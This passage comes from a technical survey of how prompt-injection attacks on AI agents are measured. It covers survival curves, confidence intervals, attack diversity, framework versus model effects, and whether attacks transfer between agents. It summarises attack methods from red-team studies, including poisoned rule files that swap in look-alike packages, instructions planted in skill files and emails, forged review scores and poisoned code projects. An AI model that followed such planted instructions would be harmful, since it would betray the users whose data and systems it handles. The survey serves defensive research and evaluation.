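Talokar and colleagues estimate the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the shares of remaining tasks that survive each strategy. For Agent A, 60 of 100 tasks survive the first strategy and 50 of those 60 survive the second, so the estimated survival is $0.6\times0.833=0.5$. If every unbroken task goes through the full budget, this is the same as counting the tasks that survive and dividing by the total. The method is useful when some runs stop early, for example after a technical failure, as long as those tasks were no easier or harder to break than the rest.

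The hazard can also show differences that a graded score misses. Talokar and colleagues compared the hazard in each language with the hazard in English on the same tasks. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard in English (95% interval), so Telugu attacks took longer to succeed or failed more often. Yet Telugu had one of Qwen3-Next's two highest harm scores. In the conversations, the agent appears to have made many of the tool calls that earn partial credit without producing the result the attacker wanted.

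### Intervals for small tests

He and colleagues tested two versions of a small agent on the same 40 cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The attacks succeeded in 19 cases (47.5%) against one version and 11 (27.5%) against the other. With 40 cases, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

A confidence interval shows how far such a figure could be from the true rate because of chance. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

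$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p=19/40=0.475$, the centre is 0.477 and the half-width is 0.148, so the interval runs from 32.9% to 62.5%. For 11 out of 40, the interval runs from 16.1% to 42.8%.

The overlap between the intervals doesn't settle whether the two versions differ, because both faced the same cases. If the 11 cases were all among the 19, eight cases would have changed in one direction and none in the other, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two sets had no cases in common, the difference could easily be chance. The two totals fit either possibility, so readers would need the results for each case to tell whether the versions differ.

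A measured ASR of zero also needs a confidence interval. One of He and colleagues' hardened agents resisted a search attack in all 40 cases, which is compatible with a true ASR of up to 8.8%.

Repeating a test adds information if the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. In STING, for example, GPT-5.1 had to run at temperature 1, so its responses could differ between runs. Testers can run each case several times and average the results. Counting an attack as successful if any run succeeds would instead measure an attacker who gets several attempts. More runs can't make up for too few tasks. Running 40 tasks five times each produces 200 results, but these still provide little evidence about how the agent would behave on a new task.

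The same problem arises when many attacks share a task, which statisticians call clustering. If $n$ results come in groups of $m$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Here $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups and 1 if they are always the same. STING's 176 prompts are 44 tasks in four wordings each. With $\rho=0.5$, they are worth about 70 independent prompts, and with $\rho=1$ only 44. The published intervals for STING's discovery curves treat the prompts as independent, so they are probably too narrow. A simple remedy is to estimate the interval by resampling whole tasks, with all four wordings together.

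The 40 cases from He and colleagues contain only 17 different attacker goals, and all ten of the Slack cases share one. If cases with the same goal always had the same result, the 40 would give only as much information as about eight independent cases, and the interval around 47.5% would run from roughly 20% to 77%. The right interval is probably wider than the earlier one and narrower than this one. Neither interval accounts for randomness in training, which could make the agent stronger or weaker if it were retrained on the same data.

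### Why a count of successful attacks isn't coverage

Both versions in that comparison were Qwen3-4B, retrained on different collections of successful attacks. Developers often harden agents this way, assuming that a tool that finds more successful attacks provides better training material. He et al. tested this assumption with two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice cases from another benchmark. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

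He and colleagues retrained the model on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to copy the actions it had taken when there was no attack. They repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B, then tested every version against three attacks absent from the training data. The table gives the number of successes out of 40 for the most successful of the three attacks, with the size of each training collection in brackets. The last column is for PIPETTE, the team's own tool.

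| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (4,282) | 19 (7,132) | 8 (8,299) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (4,282) | 5 (7,132) | 1 (8,299) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (1,671) | 11 (1,783) | 4 (2,112) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (1,671) | 8 (1,783) | 2 (2,112) |

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* opens with the finding that PISmith's larger collection of attacks trained the weaker defence in three of the four tests. Only one of the gaps is large. The comparison of 7,132 attacks with 4,282 applies only to Qwen3-4B, where the two training methods gave opposite results. On Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger, and the gaps were one and two cases. If each test were a coin toss, PISmith would have a 31% chance of doing worse in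 at least three of the four.

He and colleagues chose these 40 cases because simpler attacks had already succeeded on them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't represent AgentDojo as a whole.

The results show that the number of successful attacks in a collection poorly predicts how much an agent will learn from them. They do not show that large collections are harmful, since PIPETTE's were the largest and trained the strongest defence in every test.

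He and colleagues think the reason is repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing that trick. Both tools have safeguards against repetition, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied the safeguards by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

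He and colleagues measured variety of technique by having a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reducing the descriptions to 32 basic techniques. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well these techniques explained a separate set of attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the second of nine checks. PIPETTE, which rewards its attacker for successful attacks that the known techniques don't explain, reached about 0.60.

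This supports the explanation without proving it. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and PIPETTE's attacker was trained on grades from the same model. The separate attacks all came from one family, which forges the markers that divide a conversation into messages. He et al. don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

Other tools measure variety differently. *AutoPI* (2026) reports diversity of technique as a goal in its own right, and notes that most earlier injection tools optimised ASR and left diversity implicit. *PI-Hunter* (2026) uses entropy to measure the diversity of the compromised sources and planted instructions that it finds. If a share $p_i$ of the attacks uses technique $i$, the entropy is

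$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

and $e^H$ can be read as an effective number of techniques. A collection of 1,000 attacks divided equally among four techniques has an effective number of 4. If 970 of them use one technique and ten use each of the others, it is about 1.2. The result depends on how finely the tester divides the techniques.

Testers can avoid classifying techniques by pooling the attacks and counting the cases that at least one of them breaks. *Render Before Reading* did this in AgentDojo's banking environment, using attacks found by three methods. The pooled figure can exceed the best single attacker's ASR because different attacks may break different cases. Adding variants of an attack doesn't raise the figure unless they break new cases. But the figure covers only the cases in the test, and the attacker gets one try at each case for every attack in the pool.

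## The same model in different agent frameworks

A developer who wants to build an assistant like Dana's can often find an attack success rate (ASR) for the model she has in mind, but testers probably measured it in a framework she won't use. How much the rate changes when only the framework changes is disputed, with published estimates ranging from under three percentage points to more than 26.

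### Framework parts that can change an attack's outcome

A framework controls what the model reads and what happens to its tool calls. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework with defences that act when content comes in, when the model proposes an action, when a tool runs and when the agent's state changes.

Before outside content such as the fake invoice reaches the model, SafeHarness strips hidden characters and searches for phrases typical of injections. If it finds any, a second model removes the commands and keeps the facts. The framework then tags the text with its source and a trust level, which later checks can use.

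Where the text appears also matters. Some frameworks accept skill files, which explain how to do a certain kind of task, and agents tend to treat them as procedures to follow. An agent is therefore more likely to follow an instruction to copy payment summaries to an outside address if it appears in a skill file than if it appears in an email.

A label can be as simple as a paragraph in the system prompt. Jain and colleagues used one to tell their defenders to trust the main part of the input over later additions that contradicted it. Over six scenarios, attacks succeeded in 110 of 270 battles without the paragraph and in 70 of 270 with it. The paragraph describes almost exactly the trick used in the conference scenario, where the attacker forges corrected review scores, and successes there fell from 13 of 45 to none. It has no bearing on the trick in the secret password scenario, where successes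 stayed at 18 of 45.

Attackers can also use tool descriptions, which are part of the prompt and are written by whoever supplies the tool. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested several frameworks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal. Attacks through tools succeeded much less often in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, than in OpenAI's Agents SDK or Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK).

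The framework's handling of memory matters too, both for planted rules that persist between sessions and for a defender's chance of noticing repeated attacks.

The loop that runs an agent can affect when the model has a chance to refuse. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that agents in the OpenAI and Google frameworks often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. They suspect this happens because these agents call several tools in one batch, which leaves little room to consider the consequences of each call. A framework that ran one call at a time, or had the model review its plan first, would give the model more chances to stop. Planning could also help the attacker if a planted instruction gets into the plan and the model follows it in later steps without reconsidering it.

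Permissions can stop an attack even after it has misled the model. SafeHarness first checks whether the agent may use the tool. Rules then score the call's risk, approving low-risk calls and blocking high-risk ones. A judge model examines the calls in between, and if the result is still uncertain, it assesses whether the user's request or an injection more likely caused the call. Lin and colleagues report that the whole system cut attack success by about 42% on average compared with no protection.

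Approval requests are hard to test because an automated test has no user to answer them. Approving every request removes the protection, but rejecting every request assumes that users never click "yes" by mistake. Either choice is defensible as long as the tester reports it.

### Running every model in every framework

To separate the framework's effect from the model's, testers need a crossed experiment. They run every model in every framework several times, with the same tools, tasks, attacks, budget and judge.

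Keeping the tools the same across frameworks is difficult because each framework comes with its own tools and system prompts. Standardising these removes some of the differences testers want to measure. Testers who keep the defaults can see how the products differ but not why, so a thorough study would test the frameworks both ways.

Here are invented results for two models in two frameworks, with 100 attacked cases per combination.

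| | Framework X | Framework Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Model B | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Average | 30% | 50% | 40% |

Averaged over the two models, moving from X to Y raises ASR by 20 points. This is the main effect of the framework. The main effect of the model is 30 points. But neither model's ASR rises by 20 points when it moves to Y. Model A's rises by 10 and Model B's by 30. The difference between these two changes is the interaction:

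$$(70-40)-(30-20)=20 \text{ points}$$

If the two effects added up without interacting, Model B in Framework Y would have an ASR of 50%. A tester who assumed this instead of testing the combination would underestimate its ASR by 20 points.

Interactions also take more data to measure than main effects. If the cases are independent, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 9 points for the framework's main effect and about 18 for the interaction. Halving a margin takes four times as many cases. Testers also need to run each combination several times, because with one run they can't tell whether the combination is unusually weak or the run was unusual.

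DTap's headline figures don't cover every model in every framework, which makes it hard to separate a framework's effect from a model's. The highest attack success rate for direct misuse, 59.6%, came from OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute such high rates to open models, which they found more willing to follow harmful requests, so the figure is weak evidence about OpenClaw itself.

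### Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three frameworks

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested part of such a grid in *CLAWSAFETY*. Their benchmark has 120 cases in five professional settings, including finance, law and healthcare administration. Each case is a conversation of up to 64 turns about ordinary work. Well into the conversation, the agent encounters an instruction planted in a skill file, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. They ran each case three times and used the majority result.

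Five models were tested in OpenClaw, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also tested in two other frameworks, Nanobot and NemoClaw. NemoClaw is Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with restricted network access and isolated files.

| Framework, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
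| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

The overall rate differs by up to 8.6 points, and the most dangerous entry point also changes, from skill files in OpenClaw to email in Nanobot. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the combination of model and framework.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the frameworks may have been tested on different cases. OpenClaw's rates fit the benchmark's 40 cases per entry point. Some of the other rates are impossible with 40 cases and a majority result for each, but all of them fit 24, which would match three of the five professional settings. The reported total of 2,520 runs is evidence against this, since it equals all 120 cases run three times in each of seven combinations. If the case sets do differ, the choice of settings could explain part of the gap, because attacks succeeded most often in the DevOps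 setting and least often in the legal one.

With these case counts, the 95% interval for the 8.6-point difference runs from about −6 to +23 points. Assuming 120 cases in each framework narrows the interval, but it still includes zero. The change in ranking is just as uncertain, since skill files beat email by only four cases out of 40 in OpenClaw, and email beat skill files by only three out of 24 in Nanobot. A test on matched cases could be more sensitive, but it would need the results for each case.

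NemoClaw's restrictions didn't lower the overall attack success rate. This may be partly because putting the attacker's values into a draft email counts as success, and limits on network access can't prevent that.

The choice of model made a much bigger difference. In OpenClaw, the five models ranged from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. Wei and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.1 in the other frameworks, so they can't show whether its result would have changed there, or by how much.

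### Four models in four coding frameworks

*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), a study of coding agents, comes closest to a full grid. The researchers, a different team from the one behind *MemoryDojo*, hid harmful code in software projects so that an agent would run it while doing a legitimate task. Each attack was meant to steal secrets, delete files, change security settings or install a backdoor, and a program checked whether the harm had occurred.

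They built the attacks against four agents, each with its usual model: Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, OpenClaw with GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's framework with V4-Flash. This produced 384 poisoned projects. They then replayed the projects on all 16 combinations of model and framework.

The table gives the average ASR over the four forms of harm, calculated from the published results. Each row leaves out the attacks built against that model's usual agent, since those had by definition succeeded against that agent.

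| Backbone model | Codex | OpenClaw | DeepSeek's framework | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.7% | 62.3% | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| V4-Flash | 60.8% | 58.7% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.8% | 55.7% | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 27.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 29.1% |

Switching frameworks changed ASR by up to 9.1 points for V4-Flash and up to 7.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna, but by less than three for the other two models. Switching models within one framework changed ASR by 22 to 31 points. That range is based on a common set of attacks for all four models, unlike the columns of this table. Opus 4.8 was the safest model in every framework.

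The framework's effect may depend on the model. Two models did somewhat better in Claude Code than in Codex, while the other two barely changed. However, the percentages are consistent with a single replay per project, and the margin of error on the 9.1-point gap is about eight points if the runs are independent. Some of these small differences may be due to chance.

Changing the model version could affect the ASR more than any change of framework. In OpenClaw, replacing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 roughly halved the ASR, from 55.7% to 28.4%. But an upgrade doesn't always help. In DeepSeek's framework, V4-Pro had a higher ASR than V4-Flash (61.4% against 53.6%).

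Some features of the design make a large framework effect less likely. Yang, Hou and colleagues put all four frameworks under the same tool protocol, which removes one source of difference. The harmful part of the attack is code that does its damage once the agent runs the project's tests, whether or not the framework has labelled outside text as untrusted. Nobody adapted the replayed attacks to the new combinations, so an attacker who looked for a particular framework's weaknesses might find larger gaps.

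Yang, Hou and colleagues advise developers to choose a model for its safety before choosing an agent for its tools, which is reasonable for someone deciding between these four frameworks. They also say that vendors should invest in model-level defences instead of relying only on safeguards in the framework. Their comparison supports this less well, because they never tested the effect of adding a safeguard to a framework.

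### Twenty-one defences around one model

Jain and colleagues ran a competition in March and April 2026 that tested what defensive work on the framework can achieve. The model was always gpt-oss-20b. Competitors wrote the software around it, which built the prompts, managed the session's state and read the model's output. Twenty entries and the organisers' baseline defended against 22 attackers in the same 21 scenarios as the main study, with up to ten rounds per battle.

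The best defence had an ASR of 5.7% and the worst 32.2%, a spread of 26.5 points on a single model. The baseline, at 29.6%, was the second worst. Most of the spread therefore comes from deliberate efforts to make an ordinary set-up safer, so it doesn't imply that two off-the-shelf frameworks would differ by as much.

The low ASRs don't seem to come from agents refusing everything. The median team passed 96.6% of benign tasks on the first attempt, and teams with a low ASR did about as well as the others. The comparison is loose because the benign tasks came from the development stage, and a team may have changed its software afterwards.

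The competition also used a relatively weak model on tasks without tools. Careful prompts may help a weak model more than a strong one, and the defences could not use permissions or approval requests.

### CrewAI and AutoGen

CrewAI and AutoGen are open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant in both, with identical instructions, models and tools. It ran nine attack scenarios, including extracting the agents' instructions and stealing credentials. It concluded that most of the weaknesses come from loosely written instructions, wrong settings and unsafe tools rather than from the frameworks themselves.

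Unit 42 gives no success rates and lists the attacker's messages separately for each framework. In CrewAI, a coordinating agent delegates tasks to its coworkers, while in AutoGen, agents hand over the conversation using transfer tools, and some of the messages are tailored to this difference. The result shows that an attacker who knows the framework can successfully attack agents in either one, but not whether the same message works equally often in both.

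In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built on this work and counted the attacks that each framework's version rejected. They created a university information system with seven agents in both AutoGen and CrewAI, then tried 13 attack scenarios on each version with five models. The AutoGen version rejected 34 of 65 attacks (52.3%), and the CrewAI version rejected 20 of 65 (30.8%).

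They report 130 tests, one for each combination of 13 scenarios, five models and two frameworks. They appear to have run each combination once, since they give a single outcome for each and mention no repeats. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 13.

| Backbone model | AutoGen | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 |
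| Nova Pro | 5 | 9 |
| Grok 2 | 5 | 11 |

Nova Pro and Grok 2 account for ten of the 14 additional successes in CrewAI. With one run each, the results for individual models are very uncertain, but the direction of the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Every attack that worked in AutoGen also worked on the same model in CrewAI, and 14 worked only in CrewAI. If each of those 14 had been equally likely to work only in AutoGen or only in CrewAI, all 14 would favor the same framework about once in 8,000 times.

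A consistent difference can still come from the way the test was set up, and there are several reasons to suspect this one.

- Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as rejected if the agents made no progress, for example because they kept passing the task around. They saw this mainly with Nova Pro. An agent stuck in a loop hasn't recognised an attack.
- In CrewAI, Grok 2 sometimes invented its results, including the contents of an internal web page and a supposed secret from a file. The results table counts both attacks as successes.
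- One of the 13 scenarios asks for legitimate student data as a baseline check on access controls, so it's unclear that refusing it is the safer outcome.
- At least one message sent to AutoGen uses CrewAI's vocabulary of delegation and coworkers. If others did too, the attacks may have suited CrewAI better.

Nguyen and Husain attribute the gap to the frameworks' structure. In AutoGen, an agent has to decide explicitly to hand over a task, and the next agent sees the whole conversation. In CrewAI, the coordinator often rewords the request before passing it on, which can hide signs of an attack. The idea fits *Magnet*'s explanation for its low ASR with single prompts. Testing it would require switching these features on and off within one framework.

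### Why the estimates differ

Here are the changes in attack success rate (ASR) from the four studies with usable figures, in percentage points.

| Test | Changing the framework, same model | Changing the model, same framework |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned software projects, four frameworks | under 3 to 9.1 | 22 to 31 |
| Planted instructions in office work, three frameworks | 8.6 | 35.0 |
| University information system, two frameworks | 7.7 to 46.2 | 15.4 to 23.1 |
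| Competition, 21 defences | 26.5 | not tested |

The studies in the first two rows both found single-digit differences between general-purpose frameworks and much larger differences between models, although Wei and colleagues stress the importance of the framework and Yang, Hou and colleagues stress that of the model.

The competition doesn't contradict them. Its entries differed because most were built to resist attacks, whereas general-purpose frameworks are mostly built to get work done. A developer can reasonably expect a small change in ASR from switching between popular frameworks and a larger one from adding defences to the framework she already has. The size of that difference is unknown for a strong model with real tools.

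The university test is harder to reconcile with the others. It found big framework effects for two models and small ones for three. It ran only 13 attacks per combination, so a single attack changes a result by 7.7 percentage points. It also compared ways of dividing work within a team of agents, which the other studies didn't vary. The gap could be real for such systems, or it could come from the scoring and the wording.

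Whether the model or the framework looks more important also depends on which models and frameworks are tested. Averaged over both frameworks, the five models in the university test were within eight points of each other, so almost any difference between frameworks would have looked large by comparison. In the study of poisoned projects, Opus 4.8 makes the choice of model look more important, because without it the gap between the best and worst models in Claude Code would be about seven points instead of 22.

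Comparing whole frameworks also can't show which component causes a difference. Jain and colleagues' experiment with one added paragraph is small, but a developer can learn from it what to change and which attacks the change will stop. The same method would work for approval requests, batches of tool calls or the history that one agent passes to another.

### Runs that never reach the attack

Agents sometimes crash or get lost before they reach the planted content. These runs can badly distort a comparison, because a framework that often fails has fewer chances to do harm.

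Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested smartphone agents on 142 tasks in Android apps in *MobileWorldSafety*, with instructions planted in places such as messages and web pages. They calculate the attack success rate (ASR) only over runs in which the agent reached the attack, so that an agent that never reached it isn't counted as having resisted. The table shows four of their six agents. The last two columns show what the ASR over all 142 tasks would be if none or all of the excluded runs had ended in a successful attack.

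| Agent | Runs that never reached the attack | Published ASR | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 66.9% | 61.3% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 47.5% | 40.1% | 55.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 44.3% | 33.1% | 58.5% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 40.4% | 25.4% | 62.7% |

MAI-UI-8B has the lowest published ASR, but in more than a third of its runs it never reached the attack. Counting those runs as safe would have lowered its ASR much further, to 25.4%. Excluding them is fairer, but the agents still aren't comparable because each agent's score then covers a different set of tasks, and a weak agent probably completes the simpler ones. These figures are therefore not enough to tell whether MAI-UI-8B is safer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

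This table compares models, but the same problem affected the framework comparison in Jain and colleagues' competition. The defence with the lowest ASR, 5.7%, had 438 usable battles out of a possible 882. The published 26.5-point spread excludes battles in which a defence failed technically. Counting those battles as wins for the attacker, as the competition's own records did, gives the same defence an ASR of about 53%, the worst of all 21. Counting them as successful defences would give it 2.8%.

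Without that defence and another that often failed, the spread is 23.7 points, so the finding that defences differ widely doesn't depend on those two, although the ranking does. In an experiment that crosses models with frameworks, testers should publish the number of failed runs for each combination and compare the combinations on the cases that all of them reached.

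## Reusing an attack on another agent

An attacker who has tricked one firm's assistant will probably try the same message elsewhere. Suppose the attacker sends a supplier the fake invoice that finally worked on Dana's assistant. The supplier's assistant runs a different model in a different framework, and the attacker can't watch it respond and may get only one try. Measured success rates for this kind of reuse range from under 3% to 98%, depending on the attack, the agents and the tasks.

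### What the transfer rate measures

The transfer rate from agent A to agent B is the probability that an attack succeeds on B, given that it succeeded on A:

$$T(A\to B)=\Pr(\text{success on }B\mid\text{success on }A)$$

Suppose a tester runs the same 100 attacks on agents A and B. Ten succeed on A, 50 succeed on B, and eight succeed on both. The transfer rate from A to B is 8/10, or 80%, and the rate from B to A is 8/50, or 16%. The rates differ only because more of the attacks succeed on B. When both agents face the same attacks, the ratio of the two transfer rates always equals the ratio of the two attack success rates (ASRs), which is five to one here.

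A transfer rate also needs a baseline. Half of all the attacks in this example succeed against B, so a transfer rate of 50% would mean that attacks that succeed against A are no more likely than the others to succeed against B.

Agents don't respond the same way every time, which complicates the definition. Say an attack succeeds on A with probability $p_A$ and on B with probability $p_B$, and the tester keeps the attacks that succeeded once on A. The expected transfer rate is then

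$$T(A\to B)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_A\,p_B]}{\mathbb{E}[p_A]}$$

An attack that succeeded once on the source agent, A, may fail when repeated on A, because the first success may have been luck. If half the attacks work on A 80% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, those that succeeded once will succeed again only 72% of the time on average. Testers should therefore replay the attacks on A as well as B, and compare the transfer rate with the repeat success rate on A, not with 100%.

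An attacker can reuse an attack in several ways, and each calls for a different test.

- Replaying a frozen attack means sending the recording unchanged. The test measures the danger from attacks already in circulation, for example to an agent that the attacker can't query.
- Reusing the approach means keeping the technique, such as a forged correction from someone in authority, and writing new text for the new agent. The test measures what happens once a technique becomes widely known.
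- Adapting afresh means repeating the whole search against the new agent. The test measures the danger from an attacker who has access to that agent or a copy of it.

The results can be far apart, as they were when CAISI compared ready-made attacks with ones developed for a particular model.

### Recorded attacks on three models

Jain and colleagues tested replay with recordings from their live battles between models. They selected 62 battles that the attacker had won under a conservative check and kept every message up to the winning one. They then sent each sequence three times to each of the three models, with a fresh session for every message, and stopped at the first success.

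Attack sequences succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) when rerun on the model they had originally worked against, and in 44 of 372 trials (11.8%) on the other two models. The transfer rate was about 18% of the success rate on the original model.

| Attacks that had beaten | Sequences | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 16/36 (44.4%) | 5/36 (13.9%) | 3/36 (8.3%) |
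| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 1/36 (2.8%) | 25/36 (69.4%) | 26/36 (72.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | 3/114 (2.6%) | 6/114 (5.3%) | 84/114 (73.7%) |

More than half of the successful transfers were from GPT-5.4 to Gemini. Attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, about as often as on GPT-5.4 itself. In the opposite direction, 6 of 114 trials succeeded. The 95% interval for the GPT-5.4-to-Gemini rate is wide (47% to 94%) because the 26 successes come from 12 sequences, but it is still far above the interval for the opposite direction (0% to 12%). The transfer rate over the other five pairings was 5.4%.

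Gemini was more vulnerable than GPT-5.4 in the live battles, so the two transfer rates would differ even with a common set of attacks. But Gemini's ASR in those battles was only 1.8 times GPT-5.4's, while the transfer rates differ by a factor of nearly 14. The rest of the difference is probably because each attacker had adapted to one model's replies. The recorded attacks may therefore exploit weaknesses that the other models don't share.

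Follow-up battles in selected scenarios support this explanation. Attackers got the protected password out of Opus in 30 of 60 battles, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In the conference scenario, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. An attacker who practises on Gemini would learn to forge review scores, which never worked on Opus in these battles.

The average transfer rate also depends on the choice of recordings, because 38 of the 62 sequences had succeeded against Gemini and these transferred poorly. Weighting all six source-target pairings equally raises the transfer rate from 11.8% to 17.5%. If the three source models are also weighted equally, the transfer rate is 28% of the same-model reproduction rate instead of 18%.

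Replaying whole sequences makes the result harder to interpret. A trial used about seven messages on average, including any that had failed in the original battle. Some transfers may therefore come from a message that never worked on the source model.

Keeping only past successes also leaves out attacks that failed on A but would have worked on B. The transfer rate excludes these attacks by definition, but they are part of the risk to B. To measure the whole risk from a collection of attacks, a tester would have to replay the failures too.

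A collection of past successful attacks is also a poor way to rank models. Across all 62 sequences, the success rate was 60.8% on Gemini, 19.4% on GPT-5.4 and 10.8% on Opus. Gemini's rate is high partly because most of the sequences came from battles against Gemini. Excluding the sequences that came from battles against each model lowers its rate, to 40.3% for Gemini, 7.3% for GPT-5.4 and 2.7% for Opus. GPT-5.4's rate is then nearly three times Opus's, although the two were statistically tied in the live battles.

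### A planted rule in other coding agents

Coding agents read rule files, which set out how to work on a project, and developers often download these files from public collections. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026; not the *MemHarmBench* team) studied an attack using such files in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*. The attacker publishes a rule file with an added instruction to replace a common software package with the attacker's look-alike. The attacker knows nothing about the agents that will load the file, so the attack works only if it transfers to them. The experiment used harmless imitation packages on a private server.

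An automated search wrote and revised the instruction using the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, with OpenHands as the nominal source framework. Wang and colleagues then tried the finished text in other frameworks with the same model. They count the attack as successful when the agent's code imports the attacker's package in a task where it would normally import the genuine one. Their success rate isn't quite a transfer rate, because it includes tasks on which the attack failed against the source agent. The difference is small, since the attack worked in about 94% of that agent's tasks.

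| Framework, with Qwen3-Coder-30B | Average ASR over five packages | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (source) | 93.6% | 81.8% | 98.7% |
| Pi Coding Agent | 95.8% | 90.6% | 97.9% |
| Aider | 77.8% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Cline | 75.2% | 42.7% | 88.1% |
| Kilo Code | 68.6% | 18.3% | 92.3% |
| OpenCode | 60.3% | 15.9% | 84.8% |

(The five new frameworks average 75.5%. The paper's text gives 71.55%, which doesn't match its table.)

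The frameworks differ by up to 35 points here, far more than the 9.1 points that Yang, Hou and colleagues found when they replayed poisoned software projects. Wang and colleagues think most of the variation arises because each framework has its own system prompt and its own way of combining the rule file with the rest of the input. An attack through a poisoned project depends less on the prompt, because the harm comes from running the code.

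To save compute, the search used a model told to imitate a coding agent's whole run in a single response, instead of running a full agent for every candidate instruction. The text was therefore probably never fitted closely to OpenHands, which makes its high transfer from OpenHands less surprising and may be why it did slightly better in Pi Coding Agent.

Wang and colleagues also kept OpenHands and changed the model. Across four packages, the average ASR was 96.6% on the source model and ranged from 32.7% to 98.2% on eleven others. These averages exclude NumPy, for which the paper gives two different rates for the same source agent, 24.7% and 81.8%. The attack succeeded slightly more often on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a larger Qwen model than on the source model. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 both averaged about 85%, although the search for the attack had used only a small open model.

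Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the smallest model, had the lowest rate. Models that were better at coding tended to be more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to those models following rule files more faithfully. An attacker can therefore develop this kind of attack on a cheap model and use it against expensive ones.

For four of the models, they had also run the search afresh, which allows a direct comparison with the borrowed text.

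| Backbone model, in OpenHands | Text borrowed from Qwen3-Coder-30B | Text optimised for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.7% | 56.8% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 66.4% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 93.1% | 87.2% |

Adapting the attack anew to the target model helped a lot on the smallest model and very little on Gemma. On GLM, text borrowed from another model worked better than text made for GLM. A search can end with a mediocre result, so an attacker sometimes does better by reusing text from a search that went well on another model. The success rate of a new search is therefore not an upper limit on the risk.

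The attack success rate on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where both the framework and the model were different, ranged from 31% to 59%, depending on the package. On Cursor, a commercial coding tool, it ranged from 69% to 98%. Wang and colleagues had turned off the steps where a person confirms the agent's actions. With those steps on, a developer who reviews each installation would have a chance to catch the substitution.

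Changing the task could matter as much as changing the agent. The attack success rate was 79.3% on the main benchmark, 53.3% on data-science problems and 18.6% on 43 tasks that involved reorganising an existing code base. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rate is lower in a large project because the planted text is a smaller share of what the model reads. But the reorganising tasks also used different packages, so project size may not be the only reason.

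### Identical inputs in three frameworks

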